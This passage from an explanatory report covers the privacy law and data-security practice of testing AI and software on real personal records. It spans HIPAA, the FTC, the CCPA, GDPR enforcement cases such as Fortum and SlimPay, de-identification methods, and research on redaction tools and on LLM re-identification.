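The vendor might also ask for the same 20,000 records to test its next version, which it will sell to hundreds of hospitals. HIPAA defines operations as activities of the covered entity, here the hospital, so a test for the vendor's own benefit does not qualify. Calling the test "quality improvement" does not change this, because the vendor is improving its own product.

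A vendor that handles PHI for a hospital is its business associate, and the business associate agreement determines what the vendor may do. Under section 164.504(e), the agreement cannot let the vendor use PHI in ways that HIPAA forbids the hospital to use it, with two exceptions, one of which is for the vendor's own "proper management and administration". A vendor could argue that this exception covers testing its software. The argument is plausible when the testing addresses a fault in the hospital's own installation, but if the exception covered product development generally, the limit on operations would mean very little.

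The other exception is data aggregation, in which a vendor combines PHI from several clients for analyses that relate to those clients' operations. For example, the vendor could show ten hospitals how the sepsis model performs at each of them. The law firm Morgan Lewis warns that a vendor with this permission may still not be allowed to use the same data for broader AI development.

Before any test, the agreement should state whether the vendor may test on the hospital's records and for whose purposes, whether it may combine them with other clients' records, which subcontractors may receive them, and what the vendor must return or destroy afterwards.

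The business associate agreement should also state whether the vendor may de-identify the records, and this is its most important clause. Creating de-identified data counts as a health care operation however the data is later used, and HHS allows a business associate to create it for its own benefit if the agreement permits. A vendor that may not test its next version on PHI can then de-identify the same records, use them to test any product, and sell them. Patients never see the agreement, and a single sentence in it can give this permission, so a hospital should not accept that sentence as standard wording.

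Without that sentence, the vendor could describe its test as research and seek a waiver or a limited data set. Greene calls commercial development a gray area. HHS's commentary gives the vendor some support because it refers to drug companies' research, which is also commercial. But the vendor's claim is weaker if it keeps its findings private, since they then add little to general knowledge. Greene suggests that lawyers also consider who pays whom and who owns the resulting intellectual property, since both affect how the test's purpose appears.

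HIPAA also generally bars the sale of PHI without patients' authorisation. In 2019 Matt Dinerstein, a patient, sued the University of Chicago and Google over records that the university had shared for research on predictive models. The records included treatment dates and free-text notes. Dinerstein argued that the university's licence to use the resulting models was a form of payment. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2023 because he had not shown that the transfer harmed him, so it did not decide whether such a licence amounts to a sale.

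As with the hiring tool, the hospital can run the new version itself and send the vendor only the results. Tuning is harder to handle this way. A vendor that adjusts the model's weights on the hospital's records, for that hospital's patients, is arguably supporting the hospital's operations, but it will be tempted to supply the improved weights to its other customers.

### The minimum necessary

Section 164.502(b) requires a hospital or vendor to make reasonable efforts to limit PHI to the minimum necessary for its purpose. The rule covers operations and research under a waiver, but not uses the patient has authorised. Greene sees a "natural friction" between this rule and AI developers, who usually want as much data as possible, and advises them to document why they need each data element.

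The sepsis test needs far fewer than 20,000 records. Suppose 1,400 of the admissions, or 7 per cent, involved sepsis. The hospital could randomly draw 500 of those and 1,000 of the others. If the model catches 70 per cent of the 500, the true rate is probably within 4 percentage points of that. If it raises false alarms on 18 per cent of the 1,000, the margin is about 2.4 points. The hospital can then weight the two results by the known 7 per cent to estimate that between a fifth and a quarter of alarms are genuine. Adding the remaining 900 sepsis cases would narrow the 4-point margin to 2.4, which the hospital could justify only if its decision depended on the difference.

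This assumes the hospital knows which patients had sepsis. Billing codes miss some cases, so clinicians may have to read extra charts to establish the correct answers.

The test copy also doesn't need every field. It must include vital signs, laboratory results, ages and times, but it can use random codes in place of names and omit insurance details.

Other laws may require the hospital to remove records that the test needs. Federal rules (42 CFR Part 2) give extra protection to records from federally assisted addiction-treatment programmes, and many states do the same for HIV status, mental health or genetic information. Leaving these patients out is often the simplest way to comply, but the model's score would then no longer cover people who inject drugs, who have a higher risk of sepsis.

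### Safe Harbor and what it removes

HIPAA has two standards for de-identification. Safe Harbor, in section 164.514(b)(2), requires the hospital to remove 18 kinds of identifier relating to the patient or to the patient's relatives, employers or household members:

- names;
- places smaller than a state, except the first three digits of a ZIP code if more than 20,000 people live in the area they cover;
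- dates more precise than the year, and exact ages over 89;
- telephone numbers, fax numbers and email addresses;
- Social Security, medical record, health plan, account, and certificate or licence numbers;
- vehicle identifiers and device identifiers;
- web addresses and IP addresses;
- biometric identifiers, such as fingerprints, and full-face photographs;
- any other unique identifying number, characteristic or code.

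The hospital must also have no actual knowledge that someone could identify a patient from what remains.

A hospital can still test a sepsis model on records without dates, even though the test depends on whether an alert came early enough. An engineer can set each admission to hour zero and record that the alert came at hour 9 and the first antibiotics at hour 14, because elapsed times are not calendar dates. But without the order of admissions across the year, the hospital can't see whether the model got worse in the flu season or after the laboratory changed its equipment in June.

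Losing detailed location data matters more for a test across many hospitals than for a test in one. A vendor could not check whether its model works as well in rural counties as in cities, and would have to compare results by state or three-digit ZIP code area instead. Grouping everyone aged 90 or over into one category has little effect on the test.

Free text is the hardest part of a patient record to de-identify. A nurse may write that the patient's daughter, who teaches at the local high school, found him confused. Nothing in that sentence has the format of a phone number or a date, yet it may well identify him. Software finds most identifiers, and human reviewers are slow and also miss some. A hospital testing a model that reads only numbers can leave the notes out. If the model reads the notes, the hospital has to remove the identifying details first, which may change the model's input.

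### Expert Determination

Under section 164.514(b)(1), a qualified expert can instead determine that the risk of identification is very small. The expert applies accepted statistical methods, considers what other information the expected recipient could reasonably obtain, and documents the analysis. HIPAA sets no numerical threshold for "very small".

This standard can keep a test much more realistic. An expert might approve a file that keeps the exact hour of every reading but has each patient's dates shifted by a random number of days. But the expert's finding depends on the circumstances, so a file that is safe with one vendor on a locked system may not be safe with another. Greene notes that experts are scarce and that hiring one takes time and money. Morgan Lewis advises organisations to reassess the risk periodically, because new outside datasets and techniques can make old data easier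 to identify.

Masking names or replacing them with tokens does not by itself meet either standard, because someone with the key can reverse it. Section 164.514(c) allows a hospital to assign each record a code and keep the key, so if the vendor reports that the model missed patient 8841, the hospital can open that patient's chart. The code must not be derived from information about the patient, which rules out a scrambled medical record number, and the hospital may not disclose how to reverse the code.

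A file that meets HIPAA's de-identification standards may still be personal data under the GDPR. Greene cites the European regulators' view that such data are typically only pseudonymised, so an American vendor cannot assume that a de-identified test set is unrestricted in Europe.

### Pending changes and past enforcement

HIPAA's Security Rule protects electronic PHI in a test environment as much as in the live system. It currently treats some safeguards, including encryption of stored records, as "addressable", so a hospital may use a reasonable alternative if it documents why. HHS's January 2025 proposal would end the distinction between required and addressable safeguards and require comprehensive technology inventories, according to Clark Hill's *HIPAA Security Rule Update Delayed Until 2027*. Hospitals would then probably have to list each test server that holds PHI, and would find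 it much harder to leave one unencrypted.

The proposal is not yet law. HHS received nearly 5,000 comments, and final action has been pushed back from May 2026 to July 2027, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Feds push back HIPAA security rule overhaul to July 2027*. The government now classes the proposal as a "long-term action", according to McDermott's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (2026). In November, software makers were still objecting that it would require encryption that meets "prevailing cryptographic standards" without naming any, according to EHR Association's *HIPAA Security NPRM “Authoritative Sources”* (2026).

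A separate reform of the Privacy Rule has passed and takes effect on 19 January 2027 (US Government Accountability Office, *Department of Health and Human Services*). It mainly concerns patients' access to their records and the coordination of care. Organisations will have 180 days after the effective date to comply, and longer to amend business associate agreements (Pennic, 2026, *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule*). Hospitals that reopen those agreements could also settle which data vendors may de-identify or use for testing.

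Two of HHS's best-known cases involving developers or test accounts concerned security violations, and neither decided when a developer may copy patient records for a test. In 2014 New York-Presbyterian Hospital and Columbia University paid $4.8 million after a physician who developed applications for them tried to shut down a personally owned server, exposing 6,800 patients' records to internet search engines. In 2019 the software company Medical Informatics Engineering paid HHS $100,000 and a group of states $900,000 over a breach affecting about 3.5 million people. The states alleged that the attackers got in through accounts called "tester" and "testing", whose passwords were the same as their usernames.

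### foru International and fictitious data

Companies that HIPAA doesn't cover are still regulated by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against unfair and deceptive business practices. In January 2014 it announced settlements with foru International and its former parent company, GeneLink, which sold supplements and skincare products supposedly tailored to each customer's DNA. The companies held sensitive data on nearly 30,000 people, including genetic information and Social Security numbers.

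The FTC's case was largely about health claims that the companies could not support, but the agency also alleged poor security. Among other failings, it said, foru had given outside firms access to customers' complete personal information to develop new applications, when fictitious data would have been enough.

foru settled, so no court ruled on the allegation. The company had to set up a security programme with independent audits every two years for 20 years. In 2015 the FTC used the case in *Start with Security*, a guide for businesses, to advise them to use fictitious information in training and development.

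The Norwegian data-protection authority reasoned similarly about the sports confederation's database, but under a statute that requires every use to be necessary. The FTC had no such rule and treated needless access to real data as a security failure. The foru case is therefore a good guide to debugging but a weaker one to evaluation, for which invented records are often not enough. A company that evaluates a model on real complaints should still be able to explain why outside developers had to see them.

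The FTC can also act if a company breaks a promise to customers by testing on their data. For example, a company that says it uses customers' messages only to reply to them would deceive those customers by testing a new product on the messages. In February 2024, FTC staff warned that quietly rewriting privacy terms to allow new uses of data, such as AI training, could itself be unfair or deceptive.

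### California's rules

The California Consumer Privacy Act resembles the GDPR more closely. It applies to businesses above certain thresholds and exempts PHI that HIPAA already covers. In 2020, California changed the law to also exempt patient data de-identified under HIPAA and to ban re-identifying it. Earlier that year, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine had warned that such data might not count as de-identified in California.

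Suppose the maker of a fitness watch wants to test an infection alert on its users' temperature and heart-rate readings. The readings resemble those in hospital records, but HIPAA does not apply because the company is neither a healthcare provider nor working for one. The California Consumer Privacy Act lists business purposes for which a company may use personal information, including debugging to "identify and repair errors that impair existing intended functionality". That covers fixing a watch that records the wrong temperature, but not testing a new alert. Another listed purpose, verifying and improving the quality or safety of the company's own products, fits the alert much better.

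Even a use with a listed purpose must be reasonably necessary and proportionate, either to the purpose of collection or to another disclosed purpose that is compatible with the context of collection. Under section 7002 of the state's regulations, compatibility depends on what consumers reasonably expected, what the new purpose is, and how strong the link between them is. In the regulations' examples, repairing errors in a service that the consumer requested has a strong link to providing that service, whereas using cloud-storage customers' data to develop an unrelated facial recognition service has a weak one. The CJEU reached the same view of repairs in *Digi*. If a use fails the test, the company needs the consumer's consent.

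The infection alert falls between these examples. It would run on the same watch and use the readings for a related purpose, so the company has a reasonable case for testing it on them if its privacy notice clearly mentioned product improvement. The company would have a poor case for testing an insurance-pricing model on the same readings.

Consumers can tell a business to limit its use of their sensitive information, but section 7027 of the regulations lists uses that may continue. In one of its examples, a car rental company uses a customer's driving licence to test whether its text-recognition software reads licences accurately. The example is narrow because the software serves the same kind of transaction for which the customer showed the licence.

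California law gives suppliers more freedom to reuse client data than EU law does. Section 7050 lets a service provider use a client's data internally to build or improve the services it provides to that client, and it may offer the improved service to others. It may not use the data themselves to perform services for another client. A supplier that hosts a furniture retailer's calls could therefore test an improved version of its call service on them, which would be hard to justify under the GDPR. The permission probably does not cover using those calls to build an assistant for insurers, because that would be a different service.

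Since January 2026 the regulations have also required a risk assessment for certain uses, including processing sensitive personal information. Health data are sensitive, so the watch company would have to complete an assessment before starting its test. It would have to identify the minimum personal information it needs and weigh the benefits against the risks to consumers. It could not describe its purpose in generic terms such as "to improve our services". Companies have until the end of 2027 to assess uses that began before 2026 and continue.

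A separate trigger applies to companies that use personal information to train automated systems for significant decisions, such as those about jobs or loans. A company that only tests such a system on ordinary records would not meet that trigger.

If a test copy leaks, Californians can sue more easily than the patients in the Royal Free case could. When poor security exposes certain unencrypted data, such as names with medical information or Social Security numbers, each affected consumer can claim statutory damages without proving loss. The Act originally set these at $100 to $750 per person per incident, and the state has since raised them slightly for inflation. If such data leaked on 322,000 people, the number in Digi's database, the company could have to pay at least $32 million.

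## Security, access and deletion in test environments

A test copy can hold the same personal details as the live system, but engineers often guard it less carefully. Digi forgot about a test database, and the Norwegian sports confederation exposed records during testing. Spain's regulator, the AEPD, gives convincing reasons, though no figures, for its warning that major breaches often start in secondary systems like these.

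### Why test copies leak

Firms often bring in extra processors for development work, so more companies can reach the data. They may also use a different cloud provider from the live service. The code under test is less reliable too. Teams relax controls to save time, leave a server open to the internet and then forget to update its security. An attacker who enters through that server may also find a way into other systems.

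Article 32 of the GDPR makes no exception for tests. Controllers and processors must provide security appropriate to the risk to people, taking into account the state of the art, the cost, and the nature, scope, context and purposes of the processing. The article's examples are pseudonymisation and encryption, keeping systems confidential and resilient, being able to restore data after an incident, and regularly testing the safeguards.

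The standard is the same in test and live environments because the risk depends on the data and on who can reach them. A stolen account number is equally useful to a thief whichever server it came from. The AEPD adds that, for the reasons above, the risk may be higher in a test environment than in the live system. But the same standard can require different measures. A test set of 1,250 masked chats may need fewer safeguards than the firm's live database, and the firm can usually do without backups of the test copy because the originals still exist.

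### Fortum and the missing firewall

In April 2020 the energy supplier Fortum complained to Pika, the company that ran its digital archive in Poland, that searches were slow. Pika set up a new server with faster search software and began loading Fortum's real customer records onto it. An employee had not switched on the firewall rules, so the database was open to outsiders from 12 to 16 April. Fortum learned of this from two internet users who had accessed the database.

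The records covered 120,428 people and included names, addresses, national identity numbers and contract details. Fortum had to notify 95,711 of them; the rest were business customers or had died. In January 2022 the Polish regulator, UODO, fined Fortum PLN 4,911,732 (about EUR 1 million) and Pika PLN 250,135 (about EUR 53,000). Fortum's fine was a Polish record but only 0.18 per cent of its annual turnover, according to CMS's *Record high GDRP related fine in Poland*.

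Pika explained that it was still testing and had not yet installed all the safeguards, but this counts against it because it had already loaded the real records. It had also agreed in its contract to pseudonymise the data. UODO's *Record fine imposed on controller for personal data breach* faults Fortum for not supervising the work at any stage. Fortum had the right to audit Pika and to demand technical plans for the change, but did neither. It trusted Pika because they had worked together for years without an incident.

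The companies' challenge to the fines is still undecided. A Warsaw court annulled UODO's decision in October 2022, finding that the regulator had not established the facts clearly enough. On 6 February 2026, Poland's Supreme Administrative Court (Naczelny Sąd Administracyjny) overturned that judgment in *III OSK 445/23* and sent the case back, but did not itself uphold the fines. According to UODO's *The controller and the processor are responsible for the processing* (2026), the Warsaw court must now accept the regulator's findings of fact as complete.

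### Two French cases of suppliers testing for themselves

In 2015 a French payment company copied people's details onto a server to test a way of detecting fraud. The project ended in July 2016, but the copy stayed on the server, open to the internet, until a customer reported it in February 2020. It contained names, contact details and bank account numbers for 12,478,819 people. France's regulator, CNIL, fined the company EUR 180,000 (*Decision of Restricted Committee No. SAN-2021-020 of 28 December 2021*, 2021). The published text no longer names the company, but the GDPR Enforcement Tracker identifies it as SlimPay.

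SlimPay argued that no search engine listed the server's address and that nobody had reported fraud. The CNIL replied that attackers find such addresses with common scanning programs, and that the lack of proven harm did not excuse the lack of security. SlimPay had kept no record of who opened the server. It blamed one person's mistake, but the CNIL held that the company should have checked access both when the project began and when it ended.

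The size of a fine is a poor guide to how many people a leak affected or how long it lasted. Fortum was fined about EUR 11 for each person it had to notify, after a leak that lasted five days, while SlimPay was fined less than 2 cents per person after one that lasted more than four years. Regulators also consider a company's finances, and SlimPay was making a loss.

The second French case concerned Mobius Solutions, which ran personalised advertising campaigns for the music service Deezer. Three employees copied the data of more than 46 million Deezer users into a non-production environment, and Mobius used the copy to improve its own services. According to PPC Land's *Deezer's marketing partner hit with €1 million in processor violations*, Mobius kept the copy after its contract with Deezer ended on 1 December 2020, and says it learned of the copy only when Deezer reported a breach in November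 2022. By then somebody had posted users' data on the dark web, including names, email addresses and listening habits (Inside Privacy, *French CNIL Imposes €1M GDPR Fine on Israeli Ad Tech Firm*).

CNIL's *Data breach* (2025) announced a EUR 1 million fine against Mobius, which had failed to delete the data at the end of its contract with Deezer, had used them without Deezer's instructions and had kept no record of its processing. The CNIL held Mobius responsible for its employees' copying of the data even if managers did not know about it.

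The CNIL treated SlimPay as the controller of its fraud test, because SlimPay alone had decided to run it, but fined Mobius as a processor that had gone beyond its client's instructions. A supplier that tests its own product on a client's data can therefore be penalised whether it is classed as a controller or a processor.

### The copies an AI test makes

An AI test creates many more copies of user data than an ordinary software test, which might create one extra database, and some of those copies are easy to overlook. Suppose the telecoms firm runs its current assistant and a new one on the same 1,250 old chats, on its own servers, and has another company's model grade both sets of answers. Each chat is in the test set, and it also appears in two prompts and two grading requests, all of which the firm logs. If the model company also logs the two grading requests, there are seven copies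 of each chat, or 8,750 across the test. Rerunning the test after fixing a fault adds more.

The firm is the controller of every copy it makes or has others make for the test. The table shows where the copies end up and the usual role of anyone else involved.

| Copy | What it may contain | Others who may hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Test set | The original chats | Cloud host (processor) |
| Prompts and traces in logs | Each chat again, with every step the assistant took | Monitoring service (processor) |
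| Outputs | Answers that repeat names, addresses or illnesses | Cloud host or monitoring service (processor) |
| Sets for human graders | Chats, answers and the graders' notes | Grading contractor (processor) |
| Grading requests to another company's model | Chats and answers inside the grading instructions | Model company (processor, but controller for any use of its own) |
| Retrieval index | Old chats in searchable form | Search provider (processor) |
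| Caches | Temporary copies that speed up repeated requests | Cloud host or model company (processor) |
| Backups | Any of the above, as they stood on a given day | Cloud host (processor) |

An assistant's retrieval index is the store of passages it searches before it answers. If the firm fills the index with old chats so that the assistant can find similar cases, one customer's details may appear in an answer to another. Many indexes also store each passage as a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Although these numbers look anonymous, researchers have rebuilt short passages from them almost word for word. PPC Land's *Navigating the hidden risks of LLMs in modern marketing*, which summarises a report written for the EDPB, also mentions that retrieval raises the risk of exposure.

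The model company's role is hardest to classify when it keeps requests for a few weeks to detect abuse, because this partly protects the company itself. The firm should find out the retention period before sending any data.

If the firm hires a supplier to run the whole test, the model company becomes the supplier's sub-processor. The supplier needs the firm's authorisation and a contract that passes the same duties on to the model company. In the SlimPay case, the CNIL held that a data-protection questionnaire SlimPay had sent to some of its suppliers could not replace a contract, because it was not binding.

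### Controls before, during and after the test

The firm should begin with a data protection impact assessment if the test is likely to pose a high risk to people. European regulators' guidelines list nine warning signs, including sensitive or highly personal data, large scale, new technology and vulnerable people, and treat two as usually enough to require an assessment. A test of a new assistant on free-text complaints will often show at least two. The assessment should cover every row of the table, since assessing only the test set would miss most of the copies. If a high risk remains despite the planned safeguards, the firm must consult the regulator before starting the test.

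Next, the firm should set up an isolated test environment with its own accounts and passwords and no route into the live system. It should also keep its test data apart from other projects' data. Mobius, by contrast, stored Deezer's data alongside other customers' data. Before any chats are loaded, somebody should try to reach the server from outside. This check takes minutes and would have exposed the faults at both Fortum and SlimPay.

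Only named people should have access to the test data, each with their own account, and the system should log what they open. Without logs, a firm that discovers an exposed server can't reliably tell whether anyone copied the data. The logs should record each chat's ID, not its text, or they become another copy of the data.

The environment should also block outbound connections by default. This matters more for AI than for ordinary software, because an assistant that can search the web might put a customer's name and illness into a search query. A firm that uses an outside model has to allow connections to it, but should allow no others. A firm that can run the grading model on its own servers needs no exception, though it may have to accept a weaker grader. Inbound connections need their own restrictions, because blocking outbound traffic would not have prevented the Fortum or SlimPay breaches,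 where outsiders connected to the server.

Every copy needs an expiry date, fixed before the test begins, because people forget to delete copies when a project ends, as happened at Digi. It is safest for the storage system to delete the copy automatically unless a named person extends the date and records why. Logs and caches often have their own default retention periods, so the firm has to set those separately.

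Finally, as proof of deletion, the firm needs a record of each location, what data was there, who deleted it and when, with written confirmation from each processor. Article 28(3)(g) requires processors to delete or return the data at the end of the service, as the controller chooses. But a processor may confirm deletion in good faith and still have missed a copy. The firm can test its own deletion by including an invented customer with an unusual name in the test set, then searching for that name in the logs, indexes and caches after deletion. If the name turns up, the deletion was incomplete, but an empty search doesn't prove that it was complete.

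Engineers usually can't remove a single record from a backup, so if the firm has backed up the test copy, it will normally have to wait until newer backups overwrite the old ones. It will also normally have to keep a list of deleted records so that restoring a backup does not bring them back.

### Access and erasure requests

People have the same rights over a test copy as over the live record. Under Article 15 of the GDPR, a customer can ask whether the firm holds their data, why, for how long and who has received them. The firm does not have to provide every identical copy of a transcript, but it must mention the test. The CJEU held in 2023 (C-154/21) that people can generally ask for the actual names of recipients, so the answer should name any grading contractor or model company that received the data.

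The test may also have created new personal data. In *Nowak* (2017) the CJEU held that an examiner's comments on an exam script were the candidate's personal data. A grader's note that "the customer seems confused and may be drinking" is about the customer in the same way, so the customer can ask to see it. A note that the assistant's reply was too long is probably not the customer's personal data.

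A firm may have to erase someone's data from a test copy even when it can keep the live record. A telecoms firm may have to keep a former customer's invoices for the tax authorities, but that duty gives it no reason to keep their old chat in a test set. Refusing such a request would seldom be worth the trouble, because removing one chat from a set of 1,250 barely changes the measured failure rate. Once it has deleted the chat, the firm must tell everyone who received it about the erasure, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. It normally has one month to respond to a request.

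To do any of this, the firm has to find the person's chats. If it replaced names with codes, it should keep the key separately until it deletes the test set. Under Article 11, a firm that can't identify anyone in the data is largely excused from these requests unless the person supplies information that lets the firm identify them. This exemption doesn't apply while the firm holds the key.

These rights also depend on people knowing whom to ask. SlimPay's debtors had paid a shop or a subscription service, and most had never heard of SlimPay. SlimPay said this made a public notice about the breach pointless. The CNIL disagreed, since SlimPay's website named some of its clients and people who saw a notice could have asked whether SlimPay held their data. SlimPay also had email addresses for 6,250,310 of the debtors, about half, and had not written to them.

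### Deleting data from a tuned model

If the firm fine-tuned the model on the chats, deleting the chats does not reverse the changes to the model's weights. Under the EDPB's Opinion 28/2024, whether such a model counts as personal data depends on how likely it is that someone could extract personal data from it or obtain them by asking it questions. A firm that wants to keep its tuned model after an erasure request therefore needs evidence that this is unlikely, such as the results of repeated attempts to make the model reproduce the customer's chat.

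If those attempts succeed, the firm could filter the model's answers, but this would hide the data without removing them. Unlearning methods adjust the weights again to weaken the effect of particular examples, but it is hard to verify that they have worked. The most reliable remedy is to retrain without the customer's chat. Retraining is affordable if the firm stored its adjustments in a small separate file, as many developers do, because it can discard that file without changing the original model.

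The firm can retrain on the other chats only if it still has them, but keeping them conflicts with its duty to delete them when the work is finished. A firm that deletes its tuning set on time, as it usually should, may later have to discard all the adjustments and go back to the untuned model.

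## Removing identities from real records before a test

A firm has less to guard and delete if it removes people's identities before it copies their records into a test environment. But every way of doing this also removes something a tester might need. Suppose the telecoms firm wants to test its assistant on this invented complaint:

> Aisha Rahman, 93, of 8 Mill Lane, Norbrook, wrote on 3 March 2026 about account 4471902. We billed her twice after she came home from hospital on 27 February. Her son, the village's only vet, has cancelled her direct debit.

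### Five methods applied to one record

Masking overwrites a value with a label or blanks. Tokenisation replaces a value with a code that always stands for that value, and the firm stores the key separately. Generalisation makes a value less precise. Date shifting moves all of one person's dates by the same random number of days. Automatic redaction uses software to find and mask identifiers in free text.

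| Method | The record afterwards | What a tester can still check | What a tester loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | "NAME, 93, of ADDRESS", account ****902 | Whether the assistant recognises double billing | Whether it copies names and addresses correctly |
| Tokenisation | "Customer K58", "account A213" | Whether the same customer has complained before | What a real name or account number looks like |
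| Generalisation | "Aged 90 or over", the county, "March 2026" | Whether older customers get worse answers | Whether it works out the right billing period |
| Date shifting | Came home on 8 February, wrote on 12 February | That four days passed in between | Whether the fault followed a software update on 1 March |
| Automatic redaction | "NAME, AGE, of ADDRESS, wrote on DATE" | Most of the customer's own wording | Anything the software removes by mistake |

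The date shift in the table also turns a Tuesday complaint into a Thursday one. Engineers can keep the weekday by shifting in whole weeks, but then anyone guessing the true date has fewer possibilities to try. Similarly, tokenisation lets the tester see that one customer has written five times, but five linked messages reveal more about her than one does. None of the methods removes a phrase like "the village's only vet" unless somebody recognises that it could identify a person.

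Replacing names can also hide a fault. Suppose the assistant gives curter answers to customers with Muslim names. If masking turns both Aisha Rahman and Alice Reed into "NAME", the two get the same answer in the test, and the fault appears only in live use. The firm could instead use surrogates, which are realistic invented values, so that Aisha Rahman becomes Nadia Karim. Surrogates also help if the software misses a real name, because a reader can't easily tell it from the invented ones. But to choose a similar name, the software has to guess the customer's ethnic origin, which probably counts as processing sensitive data. For this fault, pairs of invented messages that differ only in the name would be a better test.

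Masking names also does not reliably remove the cues that could cause bias. California requires prosecutors to make their first charging decision from police reports without names, mentions of race or descriptions of skin colour. Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, estimated how well a statistical model could tell from 1,445 reports whether the arrested person was recorded as non-white. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.82 with all the information, 0.70 without the details that the law removes, and 0.63 when places, hairstyles and eye colour were also removed. A tester who masks names may therefore leave an assistant enough cues to treat groups differently, while losing the easiest way to measure whether it does.

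### How many identifiers the software misses

Free text is harder to mask than a database column of account numbers. Pattern rules find identifiers with a fixed format, such as email addresses, but they can't find a name that isn't written into them, as *Redacting Personal Data* (2026) explains. Models trained to recognise names can, though they run more slowly. General language models can also use the context. Researchers judge all three by recall, the share of identifiers that the software finds, and precision, the share of flagged passages that are identifiers.

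Burkin (2026), in *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors*, compared his own free tool with five others on 1,307 nursing notes containing 889 identifiers. The version of his tool that favoured recall combined pattern rules, a model trained on clinical notes and a language model running on a single workstation. It found 98.9 per cent of the identifiers and missed 10. Its precision was only 54 per cent, so nearly half of the passages it flagged were not identifiers, but these made up less than 1 per cent of the non-identifying text. A version that favoured precision found 96.5 per cent of the identifiers with 83 per cent precision.

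OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a free tool released in April 2026, found 33 per cent of the identifiers in the same notes. OpenAI reports 98 per cent recall for it on a public benchmark of synthetic text. Part of the gap may reflect different definitions, because Burkin counted every identifier on HIPAA's Safe Harbor list. But Walia and colleagues counted only names, which Privacy Filter does target, and it still missed at least one name in 67 per cent of 1,067 police narratives. The figure was 71 per cent for Microsoft's Presidio, an older tool, and 23 per cent for an OpenAI tool that uses GPT-5.4. It was 2 per cent for the researchers' own tool, though they had improved it partly on the same narratives.

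A tool's score on one kind of document is a poor guide to its score on another. The Stanford/Penn de-identifier, which Burkin considered the strongest open clinical model, found 96 per cent of the identifiers in the nursing notes but 74 per cent in hospital discharge summaries. Burkin had filled the gaps in those summaries with invented names, which may explain part of the drop. But real notes also have local quirks, and Palacios, Neeley and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of such quirks in *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI*, using 100 notes from children's cancer care at a Texas hospital.

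The best overall performer in that study, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, found 96.0 per cent of 5,322 identifiers at 88 per cent precision. Stanford's TiDE, a purpose-built system, found 75.9 per cent, but the researchers had switched off the list of known patient details that it normally uses. Of the 211 identifiers that Claude missed, 61 were local shorthand, such as the hospital's initials or the name of a building. Naming these categories in the instructions cut the 61 misses to 13. A firm can easily do the same by listing its own branch names and account formats.

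The human answer key was also incomplete. The models had removed 414 items that the annotators had not marked. An expert checked 49 of them, and all were genuine identifiers. In the ten notes where models and annotators disagreed most, the annotators had missed at least 227 of 1,758 identifiers, or 13 per cent. Published recall figures may therefore be too high or too low, because they leave out identifiers the annotators overlooked, whether or not the model found them.

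There is less evidence on chats. *A Comparative Study of Light-weight Language Models for PII Masking* (2025) compares two small models on real messages from Discord, a chat service. Mistral 7B masked personal details with an accuracy of 0.876 and took 15.6 seconds per message, while T5 scored 0.788 and took 1.5 seconds. Mistral is too slow for live chat, but a firm preparing a test copy needs to mask each message only once. At that speed, 1,250 messages would take about five and a half hours.

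Some of the errors come from disagreement about what to remove. In *RedactionBench*, Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues (2026) asked 85 people to redact documents. The participants agreed with the researchers' labels on 89 per cent of the details that are always sensitive, such as passwords, but on only 48 per cent of those whose sensitivity depends on context. The best of 35 models scored 0.71 out of 1 on all 200 documents. The firm has to decide whether to delete a detail such as "the village's only vet", because no tool can settle that question.

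### From missed identifiers to exposed records

Even a tool that finds nearly all identifiers can leave many records exposed. Suppose each chat contains ten identifiers and the software finds 99 per cent of them. If the misses are independent, the chance that it finds all ten is 0.99^10, or about 0.904. About 9.6 per cent of chats would therefore still contain an identifier, or about 120 in a test set of 1,250. If the software found only 96 per cent of identifiers, about a third of chats would still contain one.

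Misses are not really independent, because software that fails to recognise an unusual surname will probably miss it each time it appears. On average, the software leaves one identifier in place for every ten chats. If it always missed all ten identifiers in the same chat, only 1 per cent of chats would be affected, but those chats would keep all their identifiers. If it never missed two in the same chat, 10 per cent would be affected. The figure for independent misses is therefore close to the highest possible share of affected chats.

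Software leaves more identifiers in longer records. The discharge summaries in Burkin's test had about 59 identifiers each, and his best-performing version left an average of 2.8. The nursing notes had fewer than one identifier each, so the same version left identifiers in fewer than 1 per cent of them. A firm can therefore get much cleaner records by cutting each chat down to the messages its test needs before running the software.

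The firm should also measure recall on its own chats, as Burkin recommends. If reviewers find all 2,000 identifiers in 200 chats and the software misses 20 of them, its true recall is probably between 98.6 and 99.4 per cent. The check itself intrudes on privacy, since the reviewers have to read 200 real customers' chats with nothing removed.

A missed surname usually identifies someone in a small village, but a missed date seldom reveals who a person is. Recall, the share of identifiers a tool catches, counts both misses equally, so *RAT-Bench* (Krčo, Yao and colleagues, 2026) measured whether people could still be identified.

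### Identifying people from redacted text

Krčo and colleagues generated texts about invented people whose characteristics came from US census data, and redacted them with 12 tools. A language model then tried to work out who each text described. The researchers counted a person as identified if the model recovered a direct identifier, such as an address, or enough characteristics that fewer than five Americans would probably share them. The risk of identification was 44 per cent when the text stated identifiers in a standard form and 69 per cent when it stated them in unusual ways. The researchers had chosen people with distinctive characteristics, so ordinary billing complaints would carry less risk. The results are therefore more useful for ranking tools than for estimating the risk in such records. Tools based on language models generally removed identities with less damage to the text.

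Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested whether language models could identify 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had publicly linked their accounts to their professional profiles. The researchers summarised the users' posts and removed names, account handles and links. A model with web search correctly named 226 of the users, or 67 per cent, and named the wrong person 25 times. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. The researchers acknowledge that these users were easier to identify than most people because they had never tried to hide.

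A second experiment in the same study is closer to a test copy. Anthropic had published partly redacted interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI. The researchers tested the model on 33 transcripts in which scientists described their past research, and judged that it identified 9 correctly and got 2 wrong, though they could not fully verify the matches. A scientist's account of a project is far more distinctive than a complaint about a bill, so this result is a better guide to long chatbot conversations or hospital notes than to help-desk messages.

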